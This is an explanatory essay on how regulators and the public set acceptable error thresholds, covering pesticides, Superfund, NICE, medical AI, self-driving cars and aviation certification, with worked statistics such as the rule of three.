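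Respondents knew roughly which risks were deadliest, with a correlation of 0.82 between perceived and actual deaths. But their views of the victims and of the government's duty to protect them explained more of their priorities. They ranked terrorism 51st for deaths, second for both unfairness and the government's duty to protect people, and third as a priority. Friedman accepts that people may use these judgements to justify policies they support for other reasons. If he is right that the judgements shape people's priorities, an explanation that counts only harm, blame, fear, lobbying and cost leaves out something important.

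### Bans on pesticides

Studies of many similar decisions by one regulator can measure several factors at once. *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (Cropper, Evans and colleagues, 1992) examined how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided whether to ban pesticides that cause cancer in laboratory animals. The law required the agency to weigh each pesticide's risks against its benefits, separately for each crop. Between 1975 and 1989, the agency ruled on 245 food uses of 19 pesticides and banned 96 of those uses.

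The researchers used a probit model, a statistical method for explaining yes-or-no decisions. They assumed that the EPA gives a weight to each risk, to farmers' losses from a ban and to each type of interest group that commented, and bans a use when the weighted total is high enough. They estimated the weights from 242 decisions, leaving out three that lacked information on comments.

Each extra $1 million that a ban would cost farmers made the EPA about one percentage point less likely to ban a pesticide. The agency had no fixed level of risk below which it always allowed a pesticide. It banned the fungicide captan on 44 fruits and vegetables even though the cancer risks were tiny, apparently because the ban would cost farmers almost nothing.

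Interest groups also had a large effect. *An Analysis of EPA Pesticide Regulation*, a summary in Resources by three of the researchers, reports that a comment from an environmental group raised the chance of a ban by 49 percentage points. A comment from growers lowered it by 27 points, and a comment from academics, who mostly sided with growers or manufacturers, lowered it by 19. The average expected loss to farmers, $9.1 million, changed the chance by only about nine points.

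The ratio of two weights in the model gives the price that the EPA implicitly put on preventing a cancer. In one version of the model, the weight is 0.00067 for each extra cancer per million workers who apply the pesticide, and 0.066 for each $1 million that farmers lose. One cancer a year among 10,000 workers adds up to 35 over a 35-year career, or 3,500 per million workers. Preventing it therefore has a weight of 3,500 × 0.00067, or 2.345, which is the same weight as about $35.5 million in farmers' losses (2.345/0.066). The same method gives only $60,000 for a cancer among people who eat the food.

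The $35.5 million figure is based on an assumed 10,000 workers. Cropper and colleagues say that the number of workers applying a pesticide to a given crop may range from a few dozen to a few thousand. With 2,000 workers, the price would be about $178 million.

The EPA protected workers far more than consumers, even though workers choose the job and consumers seldom know what residues they eat. This is evidence against consent as a general rule. The EPA may have protected workers more partly because each worker's risk was much larger, with a median of 1 in 100,000 over a lifetime against 2.3 in 100 million for a consumer. Workers are also a small, identifiable group, and officials may have discounted the consumer estimates because they knew these were too high.

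The effect of interest groups is harder to interpret. Environmental groups commented more often when a pesticide endangered marine life, and growers did so when they stood to lose more, so some of their apparent influence may reflect the merits of the case. The researchers couldn't measure the influence of manufacturers, who commented on nearly every decision. They also lacked estimates of workers' cancer risk for almost half the uses. One pesticide, captan, accounted for 44 of the 96 bans.

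### Toxic waste clean-ups

Politics and misperception seem to have mattered more in Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up the worst toxic waste sites. Viscusi and Hamilton (1999), in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, studied clean-up decisions at 130 sites and found that officials' target risk levels depended largely on political variables and biases in risk perception. These biases included anchoring (staying too close to a starting figure) and the availability heuristic (judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind). Political factors also affected the cost of each cancer prevented, especially at the least efficient clean-ups.

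According to a review of the pair's book by the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, sites got more attention from the EPA because of political factors such as strong environmental groups, legislators who favoured environmental protection and higher voter turnout. These are signs of pressure from the public, whereas Stigler expected industry to win. The findings support an explanation that combines visibility and organised interests, and count against the view that society accepts whatever is achievable at a reasonable price.

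*How costly is "clean"?* (Hamilton and Viscusi, 1999) found that the clean-up at most of 150 Superfund sites would prevent less than a tenth of one cancer case, at a cost of more than $100 million per case. *Superfund Waste*, in the Wilson Quarterly, adds that people lived on only 14 of the sites, but officials gave possible future residents the same weight as people already there. In one court case, the EPA justified cleaning up an unoccupied swamp by the danger to children who might eat the soil.

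The agency also used cautious estimates that compounded one another. Viscusi and Gayer (2015), in *Behavioral Public Choice*, give the example of a risk calculated by multiplying four quantities, each set at its 95th percentile. If the four are independent, the chance that all are at least that high is 0.05<sup>4</sup>, or about 6 in a million.

These results have limits too. *The Superfund Debate*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, objects that the researchers counted mainly prevented cancers as benefits. It also notes that the EPA changed its assumptions about future land use in 1995, after choosing the clean-ups they studied. Other benefits may be large. Burda and Harding (2013), in *Environmental Justice*, cite a 2011 study by Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti which found that clean-ups reduced birth defects by up to 25%.

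Researchers also disagree about how much the local population matters. Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper studied more than 100 Superfund sites and found that the EPA preferred permanent solutions, such as burning contaminated soil instead of burying it, but only up to a certain price. At larger sites it would pay up to $40 million more to burn the soil. They found little evidence that the social make-up of the area affected this choice. Burda and Harding, however, studied how long clean-ups took and found that sites in black, urban and less educated neighbourhoods had waited longer in the programme's early years, although this bias faded over time.

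### Later studies of the same kind

A later thesis supervised by Cropper, *An analysis of regulatory decisions on food-use pesticides*, covers 2,722 uses of older pesticides that the EPA had to approve again. An extra half a million dollars spent on a pesticide raised its chance of approval by 2%. The number of media mentions had no apparent effect. This is one of the few direct tests of publicity, and the result goes against the visibility view. But a count of mentions may miss the effect of a single alarming story that leads a regulator to act.

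Cost also dominates decisions about medicines in England and Wales. *The influence of cost-effectiveness and other factors on NICE decisions* (Dakin, Devlin and colleagues, 2013) modelled how the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the health service should provide, using all NICE decisions published by the end of 2011. Cost-effectiveness alone correctly predicted 82% of them. The chance of rejection was 25% for a treatment that cost £27,000 for each extra year of healthy life, 50% at £40,000 and 75% at £52,000. Evidence from patient groups had no statistically significant effect. Drug companies paid for the study, though it is hard to see how this result would help them.

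Cost is the explanation that best fits these studies, but partly because researchers chose regulators that publish costs. Pesticide law requires the EPA to weigh costs, and NICE treats cost-effectiveness as its main criterion. No comparable study covers surgeons, pilots or lawyers. None of these studies tests whether society is stricter when victims can trace the harm.

### What each explanation predicts for AI

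AI offers a new test of these explanations because regulators must set deployment thresholds (the performance or evidence a system needs before anyone may use it) for many tasks at about the same time. The explanations differ most in what they predict about blame.

AI can make errors easier to trace. A hospital can store everything a system received and produced, and an expert can often run the same version again on the same case, which nobody can do with a surgeon. A poor record is also easier to detect over many cases. Suppose the normal death rate for a procedure is 2% and the true rate is 3%. With 100 patients, the standard deviation of the observed rate is 1.4 percentage points, so the excess could easily be chance. With 100,000 patients treated using the same system, the standard deviation is 0.04 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

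AI can also make it harder to decide who is to blame, because one failure may involve the company that trained a model, another that adapted it, the hospital that bought it and the doctor who relied on it. Suppose the chance that a patient notices harm stays at 50%, better records raise the chance of tracing it to a particular output from 50% to 90%, and the chance of proving which party was at fault falls from 50% to 20%. The overall chance of a sanction then falls from 12.5% to 9%. If the law instead makes one party liable in advance, and the chance of proving its responsibility rises to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 40%.

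The blame view therefore predicts strict limits where the law requires records and names a responsible party, and lenient ones where it does neither. The interest-group view predicts that the best-organised party will shift liability to somebody else no matter how good the records are. On the cost view, records matter only if they help reduce errors. On the visibility view, a fault repeated across many cases matters mainly if it becomes a single news story.

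| Explanation | Surgery | Aviation | Forecasting | Law | Sales | False if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm | Much stricter for AI that operates or sets doses than for AI that drafts notes | Equally strict for airliners and private aircraft | Stricter for AI that can withhold a warning than for AI that can only add one | Stricter for AI used in sentencing than for legal research | Lenient where firms can give refunds | Thresholds are the same for permanent and correctable errors in tasks with similar benefits and consent |
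| Traceable blame | Strict where records show whether the surgeon or the system erred | Strict, because flight recorders exist | Stricter for yes-or-no forecasts than for probabilities | Strict for invented citations, lenient for poor strategy | Strict for specific promises, lenient for poor advice | Better records and clear liability bring no more sanctions |
| Visibility and dread | New rules after a publicised death, not after a rise in uncounted harm | The strictest rules of the five, tightened after a crash | New limits after a missed disaster | New rules after a notorious wrongful conviction | Lenient until a national scandal | Rules tighten most where no failure has made headlines |
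| Organised interests | Easy approval for AI that assists doctors, obstacles for AI that replaces them | Pilots' unions keep two pilots in airliners, even if tests show that fewer would be as safe | Few obstacles, since forecasters have little power | Lawyers may use AI that the public may not | Sellers defeat duties to disclose or check AI | Strong professions lose work to AI as easily as weak ones |
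| Achievable at acceptable cost | A threshold near surgeons' own record, rising as systems improve | Near the airlines' record, but looser for private aircraft | Approval once AI matches current forecasts at lower cost | Looser where the alternative is no lawyer at all | Light, because most losses are small | Thresholds stay fixed while the cost of avoiding errors falls sharply |

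## Whether people demand fewer errors from AI than from professionals

The five explanations predict limits on AI from features of the task, such as how permanent its errors are or how much they cost to prevent. They don't account for the possibility that people object more to an error when a machine makes it. If so, regulators may face pressure to be stricter with AI than with professionals who do the same work.

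People who want AI to make fewer errors than doctors don't necessarily hold AI to a stricter standard, because they may want better care from doctors too. Americans surveyed in 2013, for example, wanted surgery by humans to be about three times safer. The best evidence comes from studies in which people judged humans and machines on the same task by the same measure.

### Medical AI

In February 2022, a radiology department in Copenhagen surveyed its staff after its new AI system for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis misclassified its first patient. At a morning conference, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues asked staff how often it was acceptable for colleagues to make mistakes on this diagnosis, and then how often it was acceptable for AI. The average answers from 44 people were 11.3% for colleagues and 6.8% for AI (*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*,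 2023).

This was an informal phone poll of one department, including secretaries and administrators, and everyone answered the question about humans first. The averages exclude a 45th person, who would have accepted errors in 30% of cases from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person raises the averages to 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, which narrows the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3. The gap still matters in practice, because in an earlier test the AI system had made errors in 13% of cases and human readers in 10% to 14%. People therefore accepted about the error rate that human readers achieve, but their limit for AI would have ruled out a system that did about as well.

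A larger Swedish survey has a better sample but a weaker comparison. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues wrote to 500 randomly chosen doctors and 500 other adults in 2025, and 45% of the doctors and 31% of the public replied. One question described a nurse who assesses patients with chest pain, correctly refers 84 of every 100 emergencies and needlessly refers 66 of every 100 other patients. Doctors wanted AI to catch 95 of every 100 emergencies, and the public wanted it to catch all 100. Both groups wanted it to needlessly refer only 50 of every 100 other patients.

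Rasmus Arvidsson told the University of Gothenburg that a system could catch every serious illness by declaring all patients ill, but would then be useless. The respondents wanted both fewer missed illnesses and fewer false alarms, which takes more skill, not just a lower threshold for referral. Nobody could confirm that a system met the public's standard. Even a system that misses 1% of emergencies has about a 5% chance of catching every emergency in a test of 300 (0.99<sup>300</sup>). The researchers asked only what people would accept from AI, so respondents might have wanted fewer errors from nurses too.

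For *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (2024), Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues interviewed 16 women at a Stockholm hospital that was testing AI in breast screening. The women were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI, because they saw mistakes as human and expected technology to work. Many would still accept AI if it found more cancers, and all of them accepted it as long as one radiologist also read the scans. Since 16 of the 63 women invited volunteered, we can't tell from these interviews how common their views are.

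Patients with macular disease, which damages central vision, cared much less about who made the decision. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, made by AI, asked members and subscribers of a British charity to rank 13 ways of handling their eye scans. The options varied in whether a human or AI read the scan first, the error rate (5%, 10% or 20%), the waiting time, and whether a human, AI or nobody checked the result. From the rankings of the 181 people who finished, the researchers estimated how much each feature mattered:

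| Feature | Share of importance |
|---|---|
| Error rate | 34.4% |
| Second reader | 33.6% |
| Waiting time | 21.1% |
| Human or AI as first reader | 10.9% |

In the scoring behind these shares, cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% raised an option's average score by 0.79, or about 0.16 for each percentage point. Having a human as first reader instead of AI raised it by only 0.024. On average, then, patients would have accepted AI as first reader if it lowered the error rate by about 0.15 percentage points, far less than the gap of 4.5 points in Copenhagen. The average may hide strong preferences in both directions, since some patients commented that only humans should make decisions about humans. The participants were volunteers, and about half of those who started the survey did not finish it.

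The patients ranked options with a stated error rate, whereas the Copenhagen staff had to name a limit for a system that had just failed. People may be stricter with AI partly because they doubt its real error rate is as low as its makers claim.

The public also cares about who is responsible for a mistake. Ploug and colleagues (2021) found that Danes' top priority for AI in hospitals was that doctors remain ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment. This fits the blame explanation better than the idea that people simply dislike machines.

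### Self-driving cars

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for the same share of people to accept the risk. The 499 participants, all in China, saw a series of death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. One group rated whether they would accept each rate from human drivers, and the other rated whether they would accept it from self-driving cars. The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers and compared the death rates that the same share of each group would accept.

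In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey in South Korea and got a similar result. The table gives the yearly death rates that half of the participants in each country would accept.

| Deaths a year per million people | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual road deaths | 85 | 188 |
| Accepted from human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Accepted from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

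The participants also rejected the present death rate for human drivers. Half of the Chinese group would accept only about a ninetieth of that rate, yet people in China still drive. The absolute figures are therefore a poor guide to what society tolerates, though the ratio between the rates accepted for self-driving and human-driven cars may still be informative.

Liu, Wang and Vincent then looked for the cause by asking students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, both with the average safety record of human drivers. Students who imagined the self-driving car felt more fear and less trust, but only the lower trust accounted for their lower acceptance of the risk. Fear mattered more when the researchers asked whether they would take the ride. In a last study, a self-driving taxi five times as safe as a human driver got almost exactly the same acceptance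 score as the human, but the researchers didn't test whether one twice as safe would do as well.

American surveys found a smaller double standard. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked people how safe a ride-sharing car would have to be for them to ride in it. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. In a later experiment with 1,925 people, the average respondent wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Most of the demand for better-than-average driving therefore applied to humans as well, and the standard for self-driving cars was 11 percentile points higher.

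People also overrated their own driving. In one of the surveys, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers, and those who rated themselves higher demanded safer cars. To correct this, the researchers told half of the participants in the later experiment that most people think they are better than average. These participants lowered their rating of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st and asked less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change significantly. Overconfidence is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the stricter standard.

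Few of these people had ever ridden in the cars they were judging. People have remained reluctant as the cars have become more common. In February 2026, 71% of Americans told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they would be uncomfortable riding in one. But discomfort is a poor measure of the error rate people would accept. Researchers also seldom ask how risky people find the human drivers around them, as *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) points out.

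### Stricter standards for riskier tasks

What people demand of AI also depends on the task, much as it does for professionals. In the Chinese and South Korean surveys, people wanted self-driving vehicles to be about five times as safe as human drivers at avoiding deaths, with a smaller margin for injuries and property damage. The irreversibility explanation predicts this pattern.

Surgeons make a similar distinction. Pecqueux, Riediger and colleagues (2022), in *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, asked surgeons in Germany what level of error they would accept from AI. Of the 148 who answered, 66 wanted AI to perform at least as well as a specialist with more than 15 years' experience in screening, and 95 wanted this for treatment decisions, such as whether to operate. Fewer than a third wanted AI to be better than such a specialist at either task.

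The accuracy people want from AI also varies across everyday uses. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of adults in four English-speaking countries. Of the 170 who answered both questions, 67% called accuracy very or extremely important in AI tools they used for work, compared with 33% for tools they used in private life. The researchers suggest that mistakes at work can cost money or reputation, while private ones are often easy to undo. They did not test this explanation, define accuracy for the respondents or ask about human helpers. The survey therefore suggests that the stakes matter, but it provides no evidence that people hold AI to a stricter standard than humans.

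People are more lenient towards AI in practice than in their survey answers. Arvidsson and colleagues' respondents wanted AI to outperform nurses, but the paper's introduction cites surveys in which a quarter of British family doctors used general-purpose AI tools in 2025, and 17% of Americans used such tools for health questions at least monthly. Few of these users can know how often the tools are wrong, so their use is the weaker form of revealed preference and puts only a loose bound on the error rate they would tolerate.

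### The dispute over algorithm aversion

Psychologists once disagreed about whether people distrust machines. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make even small errors abandoned it for a human forecaster who did worse, which they called algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people often gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, especially on objective questions. They called this algorithm appreciation.

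The two findings can both be true, because people may expect too much of a machine until they see it fail. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research showing that people often assume algorithms perform almost perfectly, but lose trust in them faster than in humans after an error, even a minor one.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI only if they think it more capable than humans and see no need to tailor the decision to the individual. For example, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales. If they think their own medical case is unusual, they may want a doctor even when AI makes fewer errors on average.

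Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation. If one person rated a human and another rated AI, the human would get the higher rating about 56% of the time, against 50% if people had no preference. The researchers argue that resistance to AI varies greatly with context, is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it. The effect is too weak and variable to support a general rule that society will tolerate fewer errors from AI.

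### Reasons to be stricter with AI

Two of the Swedish women gave a good reason for a stricter standard. They feared that AI's mistakes could be catastrophic because they would be systematic, while one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited harm. Every copy of a system shares the same fault, so its errors are correlated and recur across many cases at once.

Suppose a country's hospitals read 10,000 scans a day, and compare two ways of reading them that both have an average error rate of 1%:

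- *Many radiologists who err independently.* They make about 100 errors a day, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. The worst day of a typical year brings about 130.
- *One AI system that reads every scan.* On 99 days in 100, it misreads about 0.5% of the scans, or 50. On the remaining day, a software update introduces a fault and it misreads half of them, or 5,000.

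The AI system makes half as many errors as the radiologists on an ordinary day, but nearly 40 times as many on its worst day as they do on theirs. If every error did the same harm, the two would be equally dangerous in the long run. But if hospitals can recall and treat only 200 patients a day, they could handle the radiologists' worst day at once, while the AI system's worst day would take them 25 days.

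A stricter limit on the average error rate would do little about this. Halving the errors on ordinary days would prevent 25 a day but leave the worst day unchanged. Trying each update in a few hospitals first would help much more, as would daily checks on a sample of scans. If staff noticed the fault after a tenth of the day's scans and stopped using the system, the 5,000 errors would fall to 500. Engineers can then correct every copy at once, which is impossible with radiologists. Correlated errors are therefore a stronger reason to set a separate limit for the worst day than to lower the average error rate.

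They also weaken second readings, a safeguard that patients value. Two independent readers who each miss 10% of cases will both miss only 1%, but a copy of the first reader misses the same 10%. The patients with macular disease valued an AI checker almost as much as a human one, but its usefulness depends on how much its errors differ from the first reader's.

Doubt about the figures is another reason for a margin of safety. Suppose a maker says its car has a fifth of a human driver's risk, and a buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that this is true. If the buyer expects the car to be 4.2 times as dangerous as a human driver if the claim is false, the expected risk is (0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 4.2), or 1.0 times the human risk. Even with no prejudice against machines, this buyer needs a claim that the car is five times as safe as a human driver just to break even. The margin should shrink as evidence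 accumulates.

### Reasons to be more lenient with AI

Philosophers had already debated whether AI should have to explain its decisions better than humans do or meet the same standard. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) extended the debate to accuracy in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*. They argue that AI that is less accurate than doctors can still be the better choice if it is faster or cheaper.

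Faster diagnosis can save lives even when it brings more errors, as in sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection in which each hour's delay in treatment raises the risk of death by about 8%. Suppose doctors judge 90 of 100 patients correctly, raise five false alarms and miss five cases. The five missed patients die, as do ten whom the doctors diagnosed correctly but too late. Now suppose an AI system judges only 80 patients correctly, with ten false alarms and ten missed cases, but diagnoses the other sepsis patients early enough to save them, so ten patients die instead of 15. The extra false alarms do little harm to individual patients because the main treatments, antibiotics and fluids, are fairly safe.

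In this example, the AI system is less accurate than the doctors, but more patients survive with it. Anyone who judges the AI and the doctors by deaths is holding both to the same standard. The example also leaves out a third option, in which doctors keep looking for the cases the AI missed and might save some of the ten.

The argument from cost is that cheaper AI frees money for other care. Suppose a clinic has $1 million for screening and one person in 100 has the disease. If doctors charge $50 a test and find 95% of cases, the clinic can test 20,000 people and find 190 cases. If AI costs $10 a test and finds 85%, it can test 100,000 people and find 850. The AI misses 15% of cases among the people tested, compared with 5% for doctors, but the clinic finds more than four times as many. This works only if enough people would otherwise go without a test.

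Mainz and colleagues accept that some savings would not justify extra errors. In their example, a hospital uses cheaper but slightly less accurate AI to diagnose stomach cancer and spends the savings on treating broken ankles. The total benefit might be larger, because many more people break an ankle than get stomach cancer, but many philosophers would still reject risking a few lives for small benefits to many people. The argument for accepting extra errors is most convincing when the savings go to patients who are at least as ill.

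The comparison also depends on which human AI would replace. Mainz and colleagues compare AI with the best doctor reasonably available, and a hospital short of radiologists may have none available until the following week. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of the Australian dermatologists surveyed wanted AI to match the best-performing dermatologist, whom most patients will never see. Even Lenskjold and colleagues, who measured the gap in Copenhagen, concluded that the acceptable error rate for AI need not be lower than for humans if AI maintains reasonable standards and helps understaffed departments.

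Delaying self-driving cars until they meet a strict safety standard leads to deaths they could have prevented. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated in 2017 that allowing the cars as soon as they were 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Liu, Wang and Vincent object that early crashes could put the public off the cars altogether, and suggest a standard between the two. If they are right, a regulator who thinks the public's standard is irrational still has a reason to take it into account.

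## Error thresholds for AI in medicine, cars and aircraft

Regulators who limit how often an AI system may fail also need a way to check that it stays within the limit. This is easy when failures are common but can be impossible when they are rare, so the difficulty differs greatly between medicine, road transport and aviation.

### How to show that failures are rare

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After a clean record, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that would produce such a record only one time in 20:

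(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So −*np* ≈ −3, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a diagnostic system makes no mistakes in *n* cases, the upper bound on its error rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. A system that makes no mistakes in 300 cases could therefore still be wrong 1% of the time. One mistake raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 470 cases to show with the same confidence that the error rate is no more than 1%.

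The rule also shows how much testing a target requires. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), American roads had about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, and the rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. To show that a self-driving car is no deadlier than this, its maker would need to drive it about 224 million miles (3/0.0000000134) without a death. A thousand cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would cover that distance in about ten months. If the car is actually 20% safer than human drivers, its maker would need about 4 billion miles for an even chance of showing that it is safer at all.

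The limit for aircraft systems, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, is far harder to check. A direct test would require 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. If the average flight lasts two hours, the world's airlines fly about 77 million hours a year, so the test would take 39 years even if every flight counted towards it. Nobody could change the system during that time, because the earlier hours might not apply to the new version.

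Engineers therefore calculate the figure from the failure rates of components, which are high enough to measure. Software does not wear out, so the industry's software standard, DO-178, instead prescribes how developers must write the code, trace it to its requirements and test it. Levy and Perl (2026) report in *Bounding the Black Box* that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified to this standard. But the software that pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft did what its specification required, so the record is better evidence that developers implement specifications correctly than that the specifications are safe.

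### The EU's "appropriate" accuracy

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't give a number. The high-risk category includes many medical devices and some systems used in education and law enforcement. The Act mostly leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, found no adopted standard, guideline, benchmark or court ruling that explains what "appropriate" means. They give the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If two people in 1,000 have melanoma, an app that tells everyone they are healthy is also 99.8% accurate, but finds none of the cancers.

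A developer must therefore decide which errors to count, how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms, which patients to test and what score is good enough. Even if the developer compares the app with a human, the score it needs depends on which human it would replace. An app that takes over check-ups from dermatologists should outperform them, but a less accurate one may be good enough for people who would otherwise see only a general practitioner.

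Most companies are allowed to assess their own compliance, as long as they document and justify their measures of accuracy. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover procedure and leave the hard choices to the companies. The researchers think no single threshold could work for such varied uses.

In the first stage of Levy and Perl's proposal, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability for a particular use and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. They compare this to a speed limit, which implies that society accepts some deaths in return for faster travel. The figure is a value judgement, so the developer should not set it.

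In the second stage, the developer tests the system without having to look inside it. For an emergency braking system that must recognise pedestrians, the test has four steps:

- *Choose images.* The tester collects images of pedestrians that the system classifies correctly.
- *Disturb them.* The tester makes many copies of each image with random glare, scratches or noise.
- *Estimate failures.* For each copy, the tester records how confident the system was in its best wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, the curve gives the chance that a wrong answer wins, even if none did in the test.
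- *Average and add a margin.* The tester averages the results across images and adds a margin for the limited size of the sample.

The curve lets the tester estimate how often failures occur when they are too rare to observe. But the estimates are not nearly precise enough for the limit in Levy and Perl's example, one failure in a billion hours. In one check on a language model, the method estimated that the model would withstand 94.44% of typing errors, and the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion.

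The margin in the last step causes a similar problem. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can differ from the true average. A margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence requires ln(100)/(2 × 10<sup>−18</sup>), or about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>, images, which would take 73 years to test at a billion images a second.

The test also begins with images the system already gets right. A system that misses one pedestrian in 20 in perfect weather could therefore pass, as long as glare doesn't make it miss any others. Levy and Perl present their braking example as a proof of concept and have not certified a real system.

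The limit of one failure in a billion hours also comes from aviation, not from roads. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the present road death rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles is about four deaths per 10 million hours, so the limit is about 400 times as strict. However, the first stage of the proposal doesn't depend on the second. A regulator could set a less strict limit for each use and check it by counting failures.

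### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more AI than any other regulator discussed here, mostly without setting an error rate. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, more than in any earlier year. Of the 1,430 devices on the agency's list, 1,376 went through the 510(k) process, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. This process requires a company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

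The threshold for a new device is therefore roughly the performance of an old one. Companies that make software to help radiologists often also compare how well radiologists read the same scans with and without it. Neither comparison requires anyone to decide how many errors are acceptable, but performance can decline over a chain of devices even if each one passes as equivalent to the last. Suppose the first device finds 90% of tumours, each successor is one percentage point worse than the last, and the tests are too small to detect that loss. The fifth successor then finds only 85%.

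Two studies found little trial evidence for AI medical devices cleared by the FDA. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked only 34 of the devices to registered trials. Three of those trials measured patient outcomes such as survival or illness. The study relied on trial registrations in the FDA's summaries and on searches of published papers, so it may have missed trials that began after a device was cleared. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which used a different method, found six randomised trials among 691 devices.

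The best trial of medical AI so far is Swedish. Kristina Lång's team at Lund University randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. Two radiologists read each scan in the standard group. In the other, AI scored the risk of cancer on each scan, and usually only one radiologist read the low-risk ones. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

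| | AI and radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The screening trial was designed to show only that the rate of cancers found between screenings was no more than 20% higher with AI than with two radiologists. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result just met the target. Screening with AI still missed about one cancer in five, but radiologists had 44% fewer scans to read. The Swedish public surveyed by Arvidsson and colleagues were much stricter and wanted AI to catch every emergency.

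Regulators have allowed AI to work without a doctor in only a few cases. In 2018, the FDA authorised a system that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, without a specialist reading them. The company had to show that the system detected more than 85% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared more than 82.5% of the others. In the company's trial, the figures were about 87% and 90%, so the FDA accepted a system that missed about one in eight patients with the disease.

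Utah went further in January 2026, when it let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system worked alone. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a mistake would show only that the error rate is probably below 1.2%, which would still allow up to 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals.

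The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, opposes replacing doctors with AI. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March called on it to draft laws to stop AI from prescribing in place of a physician and from getting a medical licence. According to the AMA, its delegates adopted policies in June under which AI should assist doctors and not make decisions by itself. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the association's head, John Whyte, made a narrower claim, doubting that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. Under that definition, doctors could give up some tasks to AI and still keep the practice of medicine to themselves.

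AI is a long way from performing operations on its own. Most surgical robots now in hospitals reproduce a surgeon's hand movements. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that an AI-controlled robot had completed a key part of gallbladder removal on all eight organs they tried, which came from dead pigs. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 31% (exact 95% upper bound). The FDA has put AI and surgical robots on its list of guidance to write in fiscal 2027 (Taylor 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

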